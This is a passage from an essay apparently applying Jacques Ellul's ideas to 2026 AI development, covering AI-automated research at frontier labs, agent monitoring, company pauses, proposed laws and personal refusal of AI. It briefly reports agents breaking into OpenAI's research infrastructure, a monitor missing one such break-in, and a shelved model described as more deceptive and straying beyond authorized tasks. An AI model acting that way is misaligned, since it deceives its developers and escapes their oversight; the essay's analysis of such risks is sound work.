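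Evidence about a society has to come from its institutions. Researchers could record how often officials overrule an AI's recommendations on benefit claims or building permits, and whether they do so less over the years. A decline could mean that the recommendations have improved or that the officials have stopped checking them. An agency could find out which by planting a few wrong recommendations, as Qazi and colleagues did with the doctors, and counting how many its officials catch.

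## Is anyone steering the development of AI?

AI research is a good test of Ellul's two laws. If technique augments itself, AI should be doing more and more of the work of improving AI, with people playing a less decisive part. If technical progress is irreversible, attempts to stop a line of research should fail or move the work elsewhere. In 2026 the companies that build the leading models published measurements of their own research, and some tried to slow parts of it down.

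### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much of the labs' research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimated its Claude models led 26 per cent of its research and development in August. The share had been below 1 per cent in February.

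"Led" here refers to "AI leads", the second highest of six levels on a scale Anthropic used, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The Chinese business journalist Lü (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据*, explains that at this level a person sets the goal, Claude does most of the work, and the person supervises, checks the result and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's example, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, and runs the pipeline again. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least the level below "AI leads", where people and AI collaborate, and none was fully autonomous.

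The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) describes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* how Anthropic got its 26% figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Claude was assessing its own contribution. Anthropic also admits that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the figure itself, as long as the grading stayed the same.

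OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In November a second OpenAI report with the same title (2026) described the uneven abilities of the company's agents, programs that work through a task in many steps. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

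The time this saves depends on how long people need to check the results. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks that would each take them three hours, or 300 hours in all. If they spend half an hour checking each result and then do the 54 failed tasks themselves, they need 50 + 162, or 212 hours. If each check takes two hours, they need 362 hours, which is longer than doing everything themselves. The 46 per cent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they presumably kept some that they expected an agent to get wrong.

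Google DeepMind at first reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from October 2026. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed in those few weeks. It's also possible that a steady index of ability failed to reflect some of AI's help, or that Kavukcuoglu was making the company sound more advanced than it was.

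| Company | Figure | What it counts | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | Research work in which Claude did most of the job | Set the goal, supervised, checked and decided |
| OpenAI | 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided | Chose the tasks and handed them over |
| Google DeepMind | 88% | Code changes that needed a person | Steered the change or wrote part of it |

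None of these figures shows how much faster research is going. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR, the research group that is also investigating Anthropic's break-ins, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On those estimates, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

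Claude can't have achieved this gain only through the tasks it led. If those tasks made up 26 per cent of everyone's working time and Claude cut that time to zero, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Most of the gain would have to come from the much larger share of work that people and Claude do together.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests and falling to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real research. Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed it because it might help other developers go faster. Ellul complained that information about a technology's effects doesn't reach the people who could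 correct it. In this case someone had collected the information, but the public couldn't see it because of competition between developers.

These figures fit the first half of self-augmentation well, since AI is clearly helping to produce better AI. It is much less clear whether this will become Good's intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck and suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic's own figure rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. At that rate, it would reach 76 per cent in August 2027 and 100 per cent about six months later. But the remaining work is probably the hardest to hand over to AI, especially choosing what to work on.

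### Who sets the aims?

For Ellul's law to hold, people must also have little decisive influence. OpenAI insists that its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its data give this some support. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

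Some of this judgment may pass to machines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project is still very different from choosing which project to pursue.

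People also find it harder to watch what the agents do. By mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work, and they made more than a billion decisions in August. Its automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. Other programs flagged about 100,000 conversation records a week, and roughly 50 of those reached a human reviewer. Fifty may be plenty if the programs rank the records well, but one kind of monitor had missed the worst of Anthropic's break-ins, so a low number of escalations isn't very reassuring. This resembles Ellul's example of air traffic, where the operation is so large that people depend on computers to keep track of it.

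Several teams at OpenAI held sessions where colleagues could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Asking agents is convenient, but it leaves fewer people practised at explaining the system to each other.

Still, people at these companies decide a great deal, such as which of forty ideas deserves an expensive experiment, but they seem less free to decide whether to keep going at all. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that when OpenAI published its account of how AI was speeding up its research in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned of growing dangers. He called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in a newsletter that about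 1,337 employees of the major Western laboratories, including chief scientists and co-founders, petitioned the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

It is odd for people in charge of a project to ask someone else to slow it down. Winner's test was whether the same things would happen under different leaders, and these appeals suggest that many of them would. A chief scientist who slowed one company alone would expect its rivals to overtake it. The appeals aren't proof, since the signers risked little by making them and rules might burden smaller competitors more than large ones. But they fit the prisoner's dilemma better than they fit Ellul's picture of technicians who can no longer judge what they are doing, because the signers have judged their work and want help to stop.

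### Is the course already fixed?

Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work tasks for training AI models, went further than Ellul in a 2025 essay, *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. Its founders want to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that people can obstruct but can't keep from reaching the valley floor. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

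Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention, which supports the view that important discoveries don't depend on any one person. Their more original evidence comes from civilizations that had no contact with each other. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found cities, roads, markets and taxes much like those at home. The essay argues that separate societies still follow the same path of technological development, because each step depends on earlier ones.

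Despite their real similarities, the two societies differed in their technology. People in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, but they never built carts, probably because they had no oxen or horses to pull them. The Spanish also had iron, guns and ocean-going ships, and these differences decided who conquered whom. Even if both societies had been bound to arrive at the same technologies, one might have needed another two thousand years.

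Mechanize also argues that people can't choose to build AI that only assists workers, because systems that replace workers entirely will be cheaper and more useful. That holds where customers care only about the result, so the argument is stronger for accounting or freight than for chess. Computers have played chess far better than people for decades, but audiences still follow human champions.

The largest gap in the essay is between its premise and its advice. Even if full automation is certain to arrive eventually, it could come in 2030 or 2130, under one company or many, and before or after anyone learns to make it safe. The timing of an inevitable event still matters, just as people care when they will die even though death is certain.

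Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of determinism in "AI as Normal Technology", also from 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and through human institutions. They distinguish inventing a method from building products, and both from the slow process of organizations learning to use them. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rearranged whole factories around many small motors.

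On this view, hospitals, courts, banks and regulators hold much of the control over AI because they decide where it is used and under what conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor think these decisions can keep AI under human control without drastic measures such as restricting who may build advanced models. They prefer to make society more resilient to mistakes and attacks.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a test of six leading models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee. A model can therefore do very well in standard tests and still not fit easily into a job. But AI laboratories adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. The median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 and was using over $600 worth a day by mid-August. Laboratories are unusual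 because their work is already on computers and no regulator has to approve each change. They also matter more than most workplaces because they produce the next models.

The break-ins of 2026 are a harder problem for the theory. They happened during companies' own tests, before any bank or hospital could decide whether to use the models. Institutions can control how they use a finished product, but that gives them little control over what happens in a laboratory before the product is sold.

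### Whom does inevitability serve?

A claim that something is inevitable is useful to the people who are doing it. If full automation will come anyway, Mechanize's founders bear little responsibility for hastening it, and critics are wasting their time. A customer who hears that every competitor will soon use AI has a reason to buy it now. Its usefulness doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to examine the argument carefully, particularly where someone uses a prediction to justify what people should buy or build.

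Not every AI company benefits from presenting AI development as inevitable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but calls full self-improvement "not inevitable". That position is also useful, because a company that wants governments to set rules for the whole industry has to believe, or at least say, that rules could make a difference.

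A claim about where technology is heading can come true partly because people act on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers eventually drew up joint timetables based on his prediction. Each supplier invested to meet the deadlines because it expected the others to, which helped the industry keep to the prediction for decades.

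Believing that refusal is futile can prevent it in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people would campaign for a limit on some use of AI if they thought it had a chance, and the campaign needs 300 of them to succeed. If an essay convinces 800 of them that nothing can be done, only 200 will join and the campaign will fail. The essay's readers will then take the failure as confirmation that nothing could be done.

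The effect has limits. Chip makers could meet Moore's timetable only as long as physics allowed it, and many confident predictions about nuclear fusion have not come true. Telling people that a machine will take their jobs whatever they do may also make them angry rather than resigned. Caraco observes that even in the United States, AI now arouses more fear and protest than hope. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns that a backlash might produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, and cites a moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

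### What has anyone stopped?

AI companies can do a lot to restrain their own work, but the effect wears off quickly. On 20 July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the newest models it meant to release. On 7 August it found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on it let researchers run the model only under tighter security.

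The following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in this kind of work fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power before this fall, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

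Ellul would have recognized this pattern, in which people restricted one technique and the work as a whole continued almost unchanged. But OpenAI did restrict a possibly dangerous model, as it had intended. Whether shifting computing power to other models defeated the purpose depends on what those models were learning. OpenAI concluded that any discussion of the pace of AI development has to cover how companies use the computing power that a new rule frees up.

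OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. This counts against automatism, because a company facing fierce competition gave up a release it could have sold. A follower of Ellul could answer that customers don't want a deceptive assistant, so the model was a worse product. Safety and commercial concerns probably both played a part. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and its rivals were free to release their own models in the meantime.

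Anthropic's record suggests the opposite. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and critics raised the decision again in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Later in the year, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that the company wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, and would do so itself if its rivals verifiably did the same. In the race game, Anthropic has gone from promising to wait whatever the others do to promising to wait if they do. The new promise is weaker, although a stronger one protects nobody if the company would break it under pressure.

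Anthropic still sets the warning thresholds for its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR can publish this disagreement, which most outsiders couldn't have done a few years ago, but it can't order Anthropic to act on it.

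The American government has so far relied mostly on agreement. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could make it easier for each company to trust what the others say about themselves, which matters a great deal in the race game. But auditing a company's safety procedures does not limit what it may build.

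On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

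Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. It is one divided by the geometric mean, a type of average, of the probabilities the model assigns to the words that actually come next. If the model assigns three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The geometric mean is the cube root of that, 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words.

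Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. The school tests went wrong in a similar way, because a limit on one score gives people a reason to improve whatever the score leaves out. This is a reason to use several measures and change them from time to time. Kaplan's offer suggests that the two companies may be able to agree on some.

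The Institute for Progress finds the word "pacing" too vague because it could cover many different policies. It also warns that slowing AI would delay benefits such as new cures. Both points are fair, and the second is a reason to be exact about what to slow.

Rivals that agree on a limit still need a way to enforce it, and competition law may treat an agreement to hold back products as a cartel. A statute would avoid both problems within one country. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, though this wouldn't by itself prevent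 accidents in testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI abilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic would in that time make as much progress as it used to make in about three years.

| Measure | What it stopped | Who stopped it | Did it bind rivals? |
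|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, July–August 2026 | Some training of its newest models, for two weeks | OpenAI | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | One release | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's decision, February 2026 | Nothing; it withdrew a promise to stop | No one | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing so far | No one | Only those that signed, and only voluntarily |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 2026 | Nothing so far | No one | Only if they agree to it |
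| The bills in Congress | Nothing; none is law | No one | They would, within the United States |

An American law wouldn't bind a company in China. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose it is six months, and American companies slow to half their pace while Chinese ones don't. The lead would shrink to three months after half a year and disappear after a year. A year would be long enough to investigate an accident, but a lasting limit would need an agreement between the two countries and some way to check it.

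So far, companies have paused particular activities for a few weeks, but nobody has made all the companies stop. This is weaker evidence of restraint than the history of supersonic airliners or biological weapons, but it covers a much shorter period. Congress took most of a decade to turn against the airliner, while leading AI companies have been asking for a common limit for only a few months.

### Refusing to use AI

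People who can't vote on an AI laboratory's plans can still decline to use its products. East (2026), in *You Don't Have to Use AI*, defends this as the "Bartleby Option", after the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers requests with "I would prefer not to." East thinks people are too quick to ask how they should use AI, when they could first ask whether they are free not to. East's answer is that they are, even if they just aren't interested.

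East objects to the way technologists talk about what "will" happen, as if they already knew the future. If that future were inevitable, nobody would need to urge others to join in. East recalls C. S. Lewis's complaint about communists who, when other arguments failed, told him to support the revolution because it was bound to come. Predicting that something will win does not show that it is good.

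East criticizes the political scientist Yascha Mounk, who had compared a writer who had never used ChatGPT to a priest denouncing railways without having taken a train. East replies that railways did have serious drawbacks, and that one can see a car's exhaust without driving. This is right about a tool's effects on other people, but less convincing about what the tool is like to use, because critics who haven't tried it have to rely on those who have. East also suggests that the more disruptive a technology seems, the slower people should be to adopt it. This is sensible when waiting does little harm and others are already finding the faults, but a patient with a dangerous illness and no other treatment may reasonably decide differently.

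The English writer Paul Kingsnorth goes further in *Against the Machine* (2025). His "Machine" is a whole way of life built on technology, money and control, and is close to what Ellul called technique. Like Ellul, Kingsnorth writes as a Christian. He recommends a kind of asceticism, which in its strict form means giving up the technology altogether and in its moderate form means setting a limit and keeping to it. Kingsnorth is a moderate, since he published much of the book's material online.

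The moderate version is a form of Ellul's non-power that most people could manage. Someone might use a computer for work but write every letter to friends without AI. Such a rule won't slow any laboratory, but it protects a skill and reminds people that they can do without AI. Each person who gets on well without a chatbot also slightly weakens the claim that nobody can.

Refusal is much harder at work. If clients pay by the page, and a translator who uses AI finishes five pages in the time another needs for two, the one without AI will earn 40 per cent as much for the same hours. Some clients may pay extra for human work, as people do for handmade furniture, but probably too few to support the whole profession. This is the difference between Ellul's manufacturer and the family with the old stove. Refusal also ends badly for Bartleby, who refuses to work, refuses to leave the office, and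 dies in prison after refusing to eat.

People also can't refuse AI that others use on them without a rule that lets them. A bank may use a model to assess a loan application from someone who has never opened a chatbot. Hollywood's writers have a rule about refusing AI in their contract. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has given people a limited right to have a person review important decisions made by a computer alone. For loan applicants, that right is useful only while the bank still employs someone who knows how to judge a loan.
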